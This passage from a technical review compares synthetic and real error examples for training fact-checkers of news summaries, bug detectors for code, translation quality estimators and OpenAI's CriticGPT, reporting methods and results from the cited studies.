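With the same 2,000 summaries, the arc classifier scored 78.7% when it learned from highlighted words and 70.9% when it learned only which summaries were wrong. The two versions have the same design, so the extra 7.8 points came from the highlighting.

A label for a whole summary leaves the classifier to work out where the error is. For a bad summary, the weak arc classifier treats links that also occur in the article as correct, and training raises its estimate of the probability that at least one of the others is wrong:

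1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the estimated probability that the article supports one of those other links. If two such links each have a p of 0.9, the formula gives 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. Training can raise this by lowering either p, and the label doesn't show which link is unsupported. With few examples, the classifier can easily attribute the error to the wrong words. Highlighting removes this ambiguity by providing a separate label for every link.

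A checker that locates errors can also help clean training data. Goyal and Durrett used the arc classifier to find unsupported words in XSum's reference summaries and then trained a summarizer to ignore those words. Human judges gave its summaries an average factuality rating of 46.5%, compared with 37.4% for summaries from a model trained the ordinary way, although they rated summaries of only 50 articles.

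### Real labels from another collection or an older system

Classifiers trained on XSum's human labels did not transfer well to CNN/Daily Mail summaries. The best of them scored 55.9%, while the arc classifier trained on rule-edited CNN/Daily Mail text scored 76.7%, so synthetic errors from the collection being tested were more useful than real errors from another.

Within XSum, the labels did transfer between summarizers. Goyal and Durrett tested the arc classifier on each of four systems, after training it with and without that system's summaries. Leaving them out changed its accuracy by less than three points in either direction. All four systems had learned from the same XSum training data, which may be why they made similar errors.

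Labels can also become outdated. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called AggreFact and grouped the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them. The oldest group came from systems that predate the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the newest came from the best specialised summarizers of about 2020, including BART. The paper then tested nine fact-checkers, four of which were ChatGPT prompts.

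On CNN/Daily Mail, balanced accuracy averaged about 10 points lower for the newest summaries than for the oldest, which contained obvious faults such as repetition. The balanced accuracy of one checker, QAFactEval, fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. About 70% of the test summaries came from the oldest group, so a pooled score hides most of the drop. QAFactEval's average, weighted by group size, is about 76%. Developers who relied on pooled scores could therefore believe their checkers were improving when most of the gains were on errors that newer systems no longer made.

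There was no such pattern on XSum, where QAFactEval scored slightly higher on the newest summaries (65.9%) than on the oldest (60.5%). Goyal and Durrett's arc classifier was trained on labelled summaries from older XSum systems, yet it scored highest of the nine checkers on the newest XSum summaries, at 73.1%. On the newest CNN/Daily Mail summaries it scored 59.4%, the lowest of the five checkers that did not use ChatGPT. Changing the news collection hurt this classifier more than changing the summarizer did.

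The real labels also depended on who made them. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries whose labels differed between datasets, and had to settle those cases themselves. Two datasets that covered the same XSum systems had very different proportions of error types, partly because their categories did not match.

The change from specialised summarizers to prompted language models was a bigger problem for the checkers. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* that neither FactCC nor the arc classifier could reliably judge GPT-3's summaries.

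### Falsesum: more natural false summaries

One response to these failures was to make better synthetic errors. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write false summaries without any examples of false ones. They blanked out phrases in a correct CNN/Daily Mail summary and gave the model a shuffled list of phrases from the article and the summary. The model learned to choose the right phrases and restore the original sentence. To generate errors, the team removed the right phrases from the list, so the model had to fill the gaps with wrong ones. This changed "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" to "Many of the children face federal fraud charges". In a second mode, the model learned to fill the gaps with information that was not on the list, which imitates extrinsic errors.

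Falsesum's bad summaries were harder to recognise as fakes than FactCC's. Utama and colleagues trained a classifier to separate good from bad summaries without seeing the article, so it could use only general plausibility and signs of how the summaries were made. It was right 82.15% of the time on FactCC's data and 69.38% on Falsesum's, where guessing would score about 50%. In one of FactCC's own examples, a name swap produced a recognisable fake by turning "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" into "Charlton coach Bordeaux".

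Utama and colleagues then added 100,000 examples from either Falsesum or FactCC to the same general training data and tested the resulting checkers on four sets of real summaries with human labels. The average score was 74.17% with Falsesum's examples and 69.02% with FactCC's. The FactCC-trained checker was especially weak on summaries that copied most of their wording from the article. It tended to accept these even when they were wrong, perhaps because many of its good training examples were sentences copied from articles.

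Some of Falsesum's negatives were mislabelled. In a check of 200 generated summaries, 14% of the supposed intrinsic errors and 19% of the supposed extrinsic ones were consistent with the article. Sometimes the model had filled the gap with the correct phrase, or with one that meant much the same.

### TrueTeacher: real summaries labelled by a model

In *TrueTeacher*, Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023) automatically labelled model-written summaries instead of inventing errors. They trained five summarizers of different sizes on XSum and used them to summarise CNN/Daily Mail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters, then judged whether each article supported its summary, which produced 1.4 million labelled examples. According to those labels, the smallest summarizer made errors in 68% of its summaries and the largest in 14%. The team deliberately included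 weak summarizers to get a variety of errors, so these negative examples are closer to semi-natural than to natural.

Ten researchers checked a sample of 100 labels from FLAN-PaLM and found 89 correct. Of the 50 summaries the model had marked as wrong, 49 were wrong. Of the 50 it had marked as good, 10 contained errors, so most of its mistakes were errors it had missed.

A checker trained on general inference examples, in which people had labelled whether one text follows from another, averaged an AUC of 0.827 on five sets of real summaries. Adding TrueTeacher's data raised this to 0.878, slightly above FLAN-PaLM itself (0.849). Gekhman and colleagues also compared TrueTeacher with earlier methods, using 100,000 examples from each method, all based on CNN/Daily Mail articles. The table gives the AUC on human-labelled summaries from each collection.

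| Added to the general training data | Summaries of CNN/Daily Mail articles | Summaries of XSum articles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| FactCC's rule edits | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Falsesum's generated errors | 0.878 | 0.754 |
| TrueTeacher's labelled summaries | 0.879 | 0.860 |

Falsesum matched TrueTeacher on CNN/Daily Mail, the source of Falsesum's examples, but on XSum, adding those examples made the checker considerably worse than adding none. A developer who tested only on CNN/Daily Mail would not have noticed. The XSum test favours TrueTeacher, though. TrueTeacher's articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail, but its summarizers had been trained on XSum, so they wrote in the style of the XSum test summaries.

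Gekhman and colleagues also separated the effect of realistic text from the effect of accurate labels. Training on Falsesum's data gave an average AUC of 0.808, which rose to 0.853 when FLAN-PaLM relabelled the same summaries. Training on TrueTeacher's real summaries gave 0.864 with FLAN-PaLM's original labels, and 0.855 when the team flipped enough labels at random to make them about as inaccurate as Falsesum's. Correcting the labels on synthetic text therefore helped about as much as replacing the text with real model output. The comparison may slightly favour real text, because random label errors usually do less harm than clustered ones.

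### Later uses of real and synthetic errors

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, cite Goyal and Durrett's findings as a reason to avoid synthetic errors when training summarizers. They instead had GPT-4o mark the unsupported words in about 112,000 summaries by four small language models.

Synthetic errors can still help when they target the kinds of error a checker misses. In *PrefixNLI*, Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) used TrueTeacher's summaries to train a checker for unfinished sentences, then looked at which errors it missed in a sample from RAGTruth. Many were subtle, such as a plausible inference that the article did not support. They had a language model write summaries with errors of those kinds and added them to the training data. F1 on other RAGTruth summaries rose from 44.7% to 47.6%.

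In *FaithBench* (2024), detectors were right only about half the time on deliberately difficult summaries from ten current language models. A prompted model later reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on that benchmark in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). Real mistakes also remain harder to detect than word swaps. In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), GPT-5.4 did substantially worse on 147 errors that newspapers had published and later corrected than on synthetic word replacements, even though replacing words could fix all of the real errors.

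## Bug detectors trained on injected bugs, then on real ones

Research on bug detectors mostly concerns mistakes people made in code, not errors in model outputs, but it separates the effects of synthetic data, real data and the base rate more cleanly than most studies of model outputs do. Real bugs come with fairly good labels, since programmers leave a record when they fix one, but *Learning Defect Prediction from Unrealistic Data* (2023) notes that collections of real bugs often hold only about a thousand. Researchers have therefore trained most detectors on bugs injected into working code.

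### Wrong variables

A wrong-variable bug occurs when a programmer types the name of one variable but means another. In this Python function, the second test should check `y`:

```python
def move(image, x, y):
    if x != 0 or x != 0:
        image.shift(x, y)
```

The code runs without an error message, but it never moves an image straight up or down. A script injects this kind of bug by replacing a variable in a correct function with another from the same function.

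He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, trained a detector on equal numbers of correct functions and functions with an injected bug. They started from CuBERT, a language model pretrained on code, and ran three tests:

1. On 336 correct functions and 336 with injected bugs, the detector was nearly perfect.
2. The team replaced the injected bugs with 336 real ones, taken from programmers' fixes. The catch rate fell by 56 percentage points and precision by 7. The correct functions were the same as before, so precision fell only because the detector caught fewer bugs.
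3. The team increased the number of correct functions to 61,539, or about 183 for every bug. The bugs were the same, so the catch rate could not change, but precision fell to 3%.

The second test shows the cost of training on the wrong kind of bug, and the third shows the effect of the base rate.

In *The Power of Types*, Chen, Hernández López and colleagues (2024) identified one reason why injected bugs are easier to find. They ran both kinds of bug through a type checker, a conventional tool that looks for operations that don't suit a variable's type. It caught 15% to 20% of the injected bugs but only 5% of the real ones. Many of the bugs it caught were variables used before they had a value. Programmers probably notice most such slips the first time they run the code, so few end up in a collection of real bugs.

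### What each kind of training data contributed

He and colleagues then trained a detector in two stages. The first stage used 147,409 injected bugs and the same number of correct functions. The second used 626 real bugs and 118,888 correct functions, so that bugs were about as rare as in the third test. The table compares this method with four alternatives on that test. The counts in the last two columns were calculated from the published percentages.

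| Training data | Precision | Catch rate | Bugs caught, of 336 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 3.4% | 35.4% | 119 | about 3,350 |
| Real bugs only | – | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Injected and real bugs in one mixture | 5.7% | 24.1% | 81 | about 1,350 |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic base rate | 35.6% | 6.3% | 21 | 38 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic base rate | 64.8% | 13.7% | 46 | 25 |

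The last two rows differ only in the bugs used in the second stage. Using real bugs more than doubled the number caught and reduced false alarms by a third. But even the best detector missed 86% of the bugs.

Training on real bugs alone failed because 626 examples were too few. A model that never flags anything is right about 99.5% of the time on that training set, and the detector didn't learn anything better.

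In the single mixture, real bugs made up only 0.4% of the bad examples, so q in the formula p/(p + q) was still almost entirely the distribution of injected bugs. The mixture also contained fewer than two correct functions per bug, so it overstated how common bugs are. Training in two stages avoids both problems. The detector first learns from the injected bugs which features of code are relevant, then adjusts to real bugs without thousands of injected ones outweighing them. Repeating the real bugs many times in the mixture might have had a similar effect, but the comparison does not include that variant.

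Even a few real bugs improved precision, but the catch rate first fell as the team increased the amount of real data from zero. It started to recover at around 16% to 32% of the full set, or roughly 100 to 200 wrong-variable bugs.

### The effect of the base rate in training

Adding correct functions to the second stage makes the detector flag fewer functions. In theory, the ratio of good to bad examples does not affect how the detector ranks functions, so a developer could get the same effect by raising the cut-off for a flag. He and colleagues compared rankings using average precision, which summarises precision across all possible cut-offs. Two-stage training scored three to four times as high as training on injected bugs alone or on the single mixture, so it improved the ranking as well as making the detector stricter.

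Training on more correct code also improved the ranking of wrong-variable bugs. Average precision rose from 7.4% to 21.0% as the team raised the number of correct functions per real bug from one to the full ratio. This does not contradict the theory, because the additional functions were also new examples of correct code.

### Wrong operators and swapped arguments

Training only on real bugs did work for wrong-operator bugs, such as `<` in place of `<=`. With 872 real bugs, the detector reached 47.7% precision and a 25.9% catch rate. Training only on injected bugs gave 9.7% precision and a 49.1% catch rate. Training on injected bugs and then on real ones gave 52.3% precision and a 44.0% catch rate, so adding the injected bugs mainly raised the catch rate.

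Many real operator bugs probably follow a few repeated patterns, which a model can learn from hundreds of examples. The researchers' manual check supports this explanation. They ran their detectors on the current code of more than 1,000 other repositories and inspected 100 random warnings for each bug type. For operators, they then removed the most common style warnings and inspected another 100.

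| Type of warning | Real bugs | Code quality problems | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Wrong operator | 6 | 80 | 14 |
| Wrong operator, without common style warnings | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Swapped arguments | 17 | 3 | 80 |

Most operator warnings were about style, such as writing `!= None` where Python convention prefers `is not None`. The detector flagged these because the "real bugs" in its training data included many fixes of this kind. Its precision is 86% for a user who wants style warnings and 6% for one who doesn't.

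The wrong-variable detector did nearly as well on the new repositories as on the test set, if code quality problems count as correct warnings. The swapped-argument detector, which looks for function inputs in the wrong order, did much worse. Its precision on the test set was 73.7%, but that figure is based on only 19 warnings. Most of its false alarms in the new repositories involved project-specific functions it had not seen in training. Two-stage training also had not clearly improved average precision for this bug type.

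### BugLab's harder injected bugs

Another approach is to inject better bugs. *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) introduced BugLab, which trains two models together. A selector chooses which bug to inject into a function, and a detector is trained to find and repair it. The selector learns to choose the bugs that the detector handles worst, so the injected bugs get harder as training continues.

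A detector trained this way found and correctly repaired 24.2% of 2,374 real bugs, compared with 21.2% for one trained on randomly chosen bugs. On randomly injected bugs, the two scored 69.6% and 69.4%, so testing only on synthetic bugs would have shown almost no benefit.

The selector's bugs were hard to detect but not especially realistic. Wrong fixed values, such as 1 in place of 0, made up 12.4% of them but only 3.7% of the real bugs. Wrong comparison operators made up 7.4% of the selector's bugs and 17.1% of the real ones. Some of the edits did not change what the code did, so they were wrongly labelled as bugs. Allamanis and colleagues checked 1,000 warnings on popular Python packages and found that only 19 were real bugs. Most of the false alarms concerned fixed values.

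BugLab's bugs can still be useful in a first stage of training. He et al. trained a graph neural network, which represents code as a network of linked parts, on either BugLab's bugs or random ones, and then on real bugs. For wrong operators, the detector caught 32.2% of bugs after training on BugLab's bugs and 11.8% after random ones, and its precision was also higher with BugLab's. Neither version worked for wrong variables. They caught two and four of the 336 bugs, while the CuBERT-based detector caught 46, so a good order of training does not make up for a weak starting model.

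### More real bugs, in balanced training

Richter and Wehrheim (2022), in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?*, also trained on injected bugs first and real ones second, but they used about 33,000 real fixes and kept the numbers of buggy and correct functions equal in both stages. They tested on 2,028 real bugs of several types, each fixable by changing one word or symbol.

| Training data | Real bugs located | Correct functions flagged |
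|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | 30.9% | 33.4% |
| Real bugs only | 16.1% | 19.3% |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs | 44.2% | 29.5% |

Here the second stage raised the catch rate, whereas in He and colleagues' study the rate fell. Richter and Wehrheim attribute the difference mainly to the balanced training data, and also to the larger numbers of real and injected bugs. The higher catch rate came with a very high false alarm rate. With 183 correct functions for every bug, a false alarm rate of 29.5% would produce more than 100 false alarms for each bug located. A stricter cut-off would reduce that number but would also miss some of the bugs now caught.

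Training on real bugs might help because of the mistakes themselves or because of the kind of code they occur in. To find out which, Richter and Wehrheim corrected functions that contained real bugs and injected random bugs into them. After a second stage of training on these functions, the detector located 32.6% of real bugs, barely more than after the first stage alone, so most of the benefit came from the mistakes.

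Training on real bugs reduced the share of injected bugs the detector located from 84.5% to 76.0%, so a developer who tested only on injected bugs would have rejected the better detector. The results by bug type also fit He and colleagues' finding about operators. A detector trained only on real bugs located almost as many wrong comparison operators as one trained on injected bugs (33.7% and 35.2%), but far fewer wrong variables (9.0% and 31.9%).

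### Injected and real bugs with language models

Current language models can review code without special training. Some have been trained for it, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, which learned partly from bugs that contractors inserted into model-written code. For a model without that training, the choice between injected and real bugs affects only how it is tested.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) is an unusually well-matched comparison of real and injected bugs in hardware designs. Its real bugs are natural negatives, because a language model made them while trying to write correct designs. Twelve language models reviewed 42 designs, each in a correct version, a version with a real bug and a version with a small injected edit. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 injected ones (1.8%), and wrongly rejected the correct versions about 22% of the time in both conditions. Testing only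 on injected bugs would therefore have put the miss rate at about a third of the rate for real bugs, but false alarms were the larger problem.

Real bugs also needed checking, because six supposed bugs in the full collection of 120 designs turned out to be quirks of the simulation software. These six accounted for half of all the missed bugs before Mahmud removed them.

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The best of its five language models scored an F1 of 0.847 on injected bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the typical real code change was 117 lines long, compared with 5 lines for the injected bugs. The researchers also counted everything a fix changed as a bug, although the fixes included formatting and unrelated tidying. The comparison therefore cannot show how much harder the real bugs were.

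Pairs of buggy and fixed code can contain artefacts of how the pairs were constructed, even when both versions are real. In *RXSynth*, Eslamloo and Roy (2026) had a language model write 4,275 pairs of buggy and fixed Java methods, modelled on real examples, and trained classifiers to pick the buggy version. On 170 real pairs, two classifiers were right 70.4% and 74.8% of the time. Choosing the shorter version was right 84.7% of the time, because fixes usually add code. On the 36 pairs where the fix added nothing, the classifiers did no better than chance, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 94% without special training.

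Eslamloo and Roy also found that synthetic training examples can leak information about a real test set. One classifier, which judged a single method at a time, had an AUC of 0.83 when its training data included examples modelled on bugs in the test set. When the team removed all of those examples, its AUC was about 0.57.

Language models can write bugs that look natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience could not reliably distinguish model-injected bugs from real ones. But a bug can look natural and still be too easy. *BugPilot* (2025) compares bugs that a coding agent introduced on purpose with bugs it made by accident while adding features. The accidental bugs were harder to fix for all three models tested.

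## Translation quality estimators trained on generated errors

In the cases so far, developers generated errors largely because they had few labelled real ones. Translation researchers have many more, including human ratings for nearly 50 language pairs published by the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Synthetic errors supplement these labels mostly by covering languages that experts have not labelled and failures that rarely appear in the labelled data.

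A quality estimator scores a translation by comparing it with the source text alone. Other metrics need a reference, a trusted translation of the same text, usually by a person. An estimator can therefore check translations of texts that nobody has translated before, and it can also serve as a reward model for translation systems.

### How experts label translation errors

Many of WMT's ratings are direct assessments, in which mostly non-expert raters give each translation a score from 0 to 100. More detailed labels follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks each stretch of text that contains an error (an error span) and records its type and severity. A minor error usually lowers the score by 1 point and a major error by 5.

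Geng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, use a version that adds critical errors, worth 10 points, and adjusts for the length of the translation:

score = 1 − (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 10 × critical errors) / number of words

In one example, a German translation of "Echidna with amethyst and magenta spikes" has a minor error, the wrong article, and a critical error, a garbled description of the spikes. The penalties are 1 for the minor error and 10 for the critical one. The translation has eight words, counting punctuation, so its score is 1 − (1 + 10)/8 = −0.375.

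This kind of labelling is slow and needs experts. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) lists only seven language pairs with MQM labels from WMT. In 2024, WMT introduced a lighter scheme, error span annotation, in which experts mark errors and their severity but not their type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100.

### SEScore2's borrowed words

Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *SESCORE2*, trained a metric without human ratings by imitating the MQM scheme on synthetic errors. SEScore2 compares a translation with a reference, so it is not a quality estimator, but its way of making errors would suit one. The method has four steps:

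1. Take a sentence from a collection of translated text and search a large store of news and Wikipedia sentences for similar ones. Pick one of the closest matches at random.
2. List the insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn the original sentence into the similar one. Add some random word deletions, and choose five edits from the list.
3. Apply some or all of the five to the original. The limit reflects an earlier finding that translation models usually make fewer than five errors in a sentence.
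4. Rate each edit separately as minor (−1) or major (−5), and add up the points.

To rate a new word, the method hides it and uses a multilingual language model to estimate how likely that word is, given the source sentence and the rest of the translation. If the source is about dogs and the edit changed "dogs" to "cats", the new word is unlikely and the error is major. Deleting a distinctive word is also a major error, while deleting a common one such as "of" is minor. The method deducts at least one point for every edit, even a harmless synonym.

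When Xu and colleagues inserted and substituted random words instead of words borrowed from similar sentences, the metric's correlation with expert scores fell by more than half.

The next table compares SEScore2 with BLEURT and COMET, two leading metrics of the time that were trained on human ratings. It shows each metric's Kendall correlation with expert MQM scores, averaged over English–German and Chinese–English. Kendall correlation measures how well two rankings agree.

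| Metric | News | TED talks |
|---|---|---|
| BLEURT, trained on human ratings | 0.305 | 0.243 |
| COMET, trained on human ratings | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| SEScore2, trained on synthetic errors | 0.287 | 0.265 |
| SEScore2, then trained on human ratings of news | 0.312 | 0.229 |

In 2022, metrics trained on synthetic errors could nearly match those trained on human ratings when scoring news translations, and could beat them on talks. Further training on about 400,000 human ratings of news translations improved SEScore2 on news but made it worse on talks. Training on real labels from one subject area can evidently make a metric worse in others.

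However, the comparison does not show that synthetic errors can replace expert labels. The human ratings were direct assessments, whereas the test used MQM scores, which SEScore2's points were designed to imitate. Xu and colleagues also used expert MQM labels from an earlier year as their development set.

### Errors from a translation model

Geng and colleagues wanted synthetic errors closer to those of real translation systems. They criticised earlier methods for producing unnatural errors or unreliable labels, and split the work between two translation models:

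1. The first model, the generator, translates a sentence that already has a reference. At each step it keeps the reference's word if it gives that word a high enough probability, and otherwise uses its own choice.
2. A program aligns the result with the reference and marks every word that differs.
3. The second model, the annotator, calculates the probability of each marked word. A very low probability makes the word a critical error, and higher ones make it major, minor or acceptable.
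4. An algorithm extends the marks to the shortest complete phrase, because human annotators tend to mark phrases. For example, if "without anyone's consent" has become "with his consent", it marks "take some action with his consent".

These errors are close to semi-natural because a translation model produces them. The reference constrains the rest of the sentence, so the words that match it are almost certainly correct. The reference also guides the annotator, which was already trained on the same source sentences and references and so has learned a good translation of each.

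Most of the benefit came from better labels. Geng and colleagues trained estimators on English–German synthetic data and measured their rank correlation with expert scores. The correlation was 0.112 when they labelled every word that differed from the reference as an error. On the same translations, using the annotator's ratings raised it to 0.310, and extending the marks to whole phrases raised it to 0.358. A word can differ from the reference and still be right, so the first set of labels marked many correct words as errors.

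### Why a model should not label its own errors

A translation model chooses words to which it assigns high probability, so if the same model then uses probability to look for errors, it flags almost none of its own output. Geng and colleagues' generator found an error rate of 1.6% in its own translations, while a stronger model found 19.2%. In one case, the generator used a plural verb for one person and did not flag it, but another model did.

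The team kept the generator the same and changed the annotator:

| Model that labelled the errors | Rank correlation with expert scores |
|---|---|
| The generator itself | 0.259 |
| A different model that had not seen the references | 0.291 |
| A different model that had trained on the references | 0.304 |
| A stronger model that had trained on the references | 0.358 |

A different annotator helped even without the references, but a stronger one helped most. Self-approval remained a problem even with the strongest model. When it labelled its own translations, the labelled error rate was only 0.1% and the correlation was 0.290.

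Geng and colleagues compared generators trained on 1 million, 5 million and 20 million sentence pairs, and the one of middling strength worked best. The weakest made plenty of errors, but its translations were the least realistic. The strongest wrote the most realistic translations but made too few errors to learn from. When the team held either realism or the error rate constant, increasing the other produced a better estimator.

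### Results with and without expert labels

Geng and colleagues tested training on their synthetic data alone and training on it first, then on expert labels from the same language pair, the order that also worked for bug detectors. For comparison, they trained the same kind of estimator on data from two earlier methods. InstructScore uses GPT-4 to write errors of a given severity, and MQMQE replaces random parts of a reference translation with words from a translation model, which also labels them. CometKiwi, a leading estimator about seven times the size of theirs, learned from human labels in many languages.

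The table gives rank correlations with expert scores on WMT's 2023 test sets. Hebrew–English had no expert labels for training.

| Training data | English–German | Chinese–English | Hebrew–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructScore | 0.121 | 0.305 | 0.317 |
| MQMQE | 0.241 | 0.065 | 0.259 |
| Geng and colleagues' synthetic data | 0.358 | 0.375 | 0.565 |
| InstructScore, then expert labels | 0.350 | 0.364 | – |
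| MQMQE, then expert labels | 0.379 | 0.393 | – |
| Geng and colleagues' synthetic data, then expert labels | 0.432 | 0.464 | – |
| CometKiwi | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.550 |

Expert labels improved every estimator. They helped most where the synthetic data were poor, but even estimators trained on the best synthetic data gained 0.07 to 0.09. Without expert labels, Geng and colleagues' estimator scored lower than CometKiwi in both language pairs for which such labels existed. It scored slightly higher in Hebrew–English, where CometKiwi had to rely on labels from other languages.

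That small lead is weak evidence, partly because the team tuned some of the estimator's cut-offs on 100 of the Hebrew test examples. The synthetic method also used expert-labelled validation data to set the thresholds between minor, major and critical errors. The comparison with InstructScore is also uneven because InstructScore supplied 10,000 examples and the new method 500,000. An estimator trained on only 10,000 of the team's examples still had a correlation 0.14 higher than InstructScore's, but it was slightly worse at locating the wrong words.

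The researchers also compared how well estimators trained with and without the synthetic first stage detected each type of error. The synthetic stage improved detection of nearly every type, from 43.5% to 59.2% for mistranslations and from 26.4% to 63.8% for "non-translation", the label for output too bad to count as a translation. These figures don't count false alarms, so an estimator that flagged more words would also have improved. Still, the especially large gain for non-translation suggests that synthetic examples help most where real ones are scarce.

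### What the leading systems learn from

Prompted language models now compete with trained estimators. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, by Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), compares dozens of evaluation systems with human judgements. The table shows how well five of them agreed with people about which translation system was better overall and which translation of a single passage was better. The scores are averages over 14 language pairs, and 1 means perfect agreement.

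| System | How it works | Comparing systems | Comparing single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted, without a reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| GEMBA-v2 | GPT-4.1 mini, prompted, without a reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| MetricX-25, estimator version | Trained on human ratings and some synthetic examples | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | Trained on human ratings | 0.526 | 0.484 |
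| chrF | Counts letter sequences shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |

The trained estimators led in neither column, partly because some of the translation systems had been tuned to score well on such metrics. When Lavie and colleagues left those systems out, MetricX-25's score for comparing systems rose to 0.747, still well below GPT-4.1's. The passages were also longer and harder than in earlier years, which may help explain why a simple letter count did so well.

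Several entries to the 2026 competition involve no training. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately for fluency, accuracy and consistency. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) prompts GPT-5.4 for a single score. They still needed human labels from earlier years to choose the prompt and model.

Garland and Berger had no such labels for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 passages, treated half as correct, and damaged the other half with random punctuation errors, missing or added words, and pieces of untranslated source text. They describe the result as "nowhere near equivalent to a real development dataset". It can reveal a model that cannot read the language at all, but it is of little use for measuring how well a model would catch a fluent mistranslation.

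Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) reports that training on human experts' error labels alone barely improved on the baseline, possibly because the annotators were inconsistent. The developers instead had a strong model label errors in real machine translations, much as TrueTeacher did for summaries. This replaces the expert annotators but keeps the natural errors.

### Synthetic examples of rare failures

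Synthetic errors play a narrower role in MetricX-25, a Google metric trained mostly on real labels. Juraska and colleagues trained it first on direct assessments from 2015 to 2023, then on a mixture of those and MQM scores from 2020 to 2023. In both stages they added a small share of synthetic examples of failures that are rare in WMT's data, such as omitted or added material, fluent text unrelated to the source, and missing punctuation. Many of these examples have a score of 25, which means a very bad translation.

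Such examples are easy to make and label, because a random sentence in the right language is almost certain to be a wrong translation. Such obvious errors also do less harm here than they did for dialogue scorers, because the metric has already learned about subtler errors from human ratings. *HydraQE* (2026), an estimator for translated speech, adopts the idea and replaces some translations with unrelated text of similar length.

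Rare failures remain a problem. Specially built tests at WMT25 showed that automatic scorers could still give high scores to fluent but irrelevant text. Some translation systems also used the wrong script for Serbian. Lavie and colleagues measured how well each scorer, at its best cut-off, could identify translations that a person had rated below 10 out of 100. On English–Serbian, a second human annotator reached an F1 of 86%, GPT-4.1 74%, MetricX-25 49% and GEMBA-v2 29%. Prompting a language model therefore does not reliably solve the problem either.

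More negative examples would not fix every such failure. In the paper *In the Blind*, Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) used CometKiwi and MetricX-24, the predecessor of MetricX-25, to choose the best of several machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the selected translations were in the wrong language. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

The input to MetricX-24 does not specify the target language. A good Russian translation of an English text would be a positive example if the target were Russian and a negative one if it were Kazakh, but the estimator could not distinguish the two cases. MetricX-25 adds the target language to its input. Kanojia and colleagues instead ran a separate language identifier and lowered the score of any translation in the wrong language. This eliminated all winning translations in the wrong language, but it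 also penalised some correct Indonesian translations that the identifier misclassified as Malay.

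## OpenAI's CriticGPT and bugs inserted by people

The strongest case for training on deliberate errors comes from CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code written by ChatGPT. It writes a critique that quotes passages from the code and comments on what is wrong with each, rather than labelling the code as good or bad.

OpenAI built CriticGPT to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI uses their ratings to train ChatGPT through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to predict the ratings and ChatGPT then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters overlook a bug, training can reward it. OpenAI also trained CriticGPT with RLHF, using people's rankings of critiques. Most of the code in its training data contained bugs that people had inserted.

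### How contractors inserted the bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The contractors came from the group that rated ChatGPT's answers and typically had about five years' experience with Python.

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote, adding a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just found it in a code review.
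3. The contractor checks that a critic model misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
4. The same contractor ranks four critiques of the edited code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth is the contractor's own description.
5. A reward model learns to predict the rankings, and CriticGPT learns to write critiques that it scores highly.

The third step makes the collection adversarial, because contractors have to insert bugs that a critic misses in at least one of three attempts. If a critic catches a bug 95% of the time, the chance of at least one miss in three independent attempts is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. For a bug it catches half the time, the chance is 88%. The rule screens out most obvious bugs without requiring bugs that no critic can find. OpenAI didn't enforce it strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers. OpenAI also updated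 the critic twice during the collection, so later bugs had to get past an early version of CriticGPT.

### Why a known bug makes rankings more consistent

Comparing two critiques of unfamiliar code is difficult because a contractor has to check every claim in both and work out what both have missed. A confident style can also sway the result. Many ordinary answers contain no serious bug, so there may be little to find. But a contractor who has just inserted a bug can see immediately which critiques caught it.

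On ordinary code with low ratings, two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Using code with an inserted bug and a description of it led them to agree significantly more often. They also agreed more about whether a critique mentioned the known bug than about broader questions, such as whether it had missed anything serious.

This advantage comes from knowing where the bug is, so a natural bug with a clear description should help in the same way. But someone has to find a natural bug before describing it, which limits the bugs available.

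### Two test sets with opposite biases

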